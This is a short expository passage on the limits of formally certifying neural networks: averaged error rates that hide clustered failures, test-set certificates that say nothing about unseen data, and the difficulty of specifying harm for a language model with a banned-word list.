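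An average can also hide where the failures are. Zhang and colleagues tested their 784-pixel network with 30 neurons in its first hidden layer on the neighbourhoods of ten test images, and found that it mislabelled an average of 9.3% of the images within two pixels of each. All of these errors were in the neighbourhoods of two images, a 1 and a 5, where the error rate averaged about 47%.

Certificates based on test sets also give no formal guarantee about data outside the set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines one such scheme, in which a company commits to a model, the client reveals a test set fixed in advance, and the company loses a deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. A count over a complete domain covers every input in that domain, but a 40-bit sensor reading may omit whatever causes an accident.

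How to write the specification is the other open question. For the language model, a list of banned words is easy to turn into a circuit, but a harmful answer can avoid every word on the list and a harmless one can contain some. The proof would establish exactly how many prompts lead to a listed word, but whether that number measures harm depends on how well the words were chosen.
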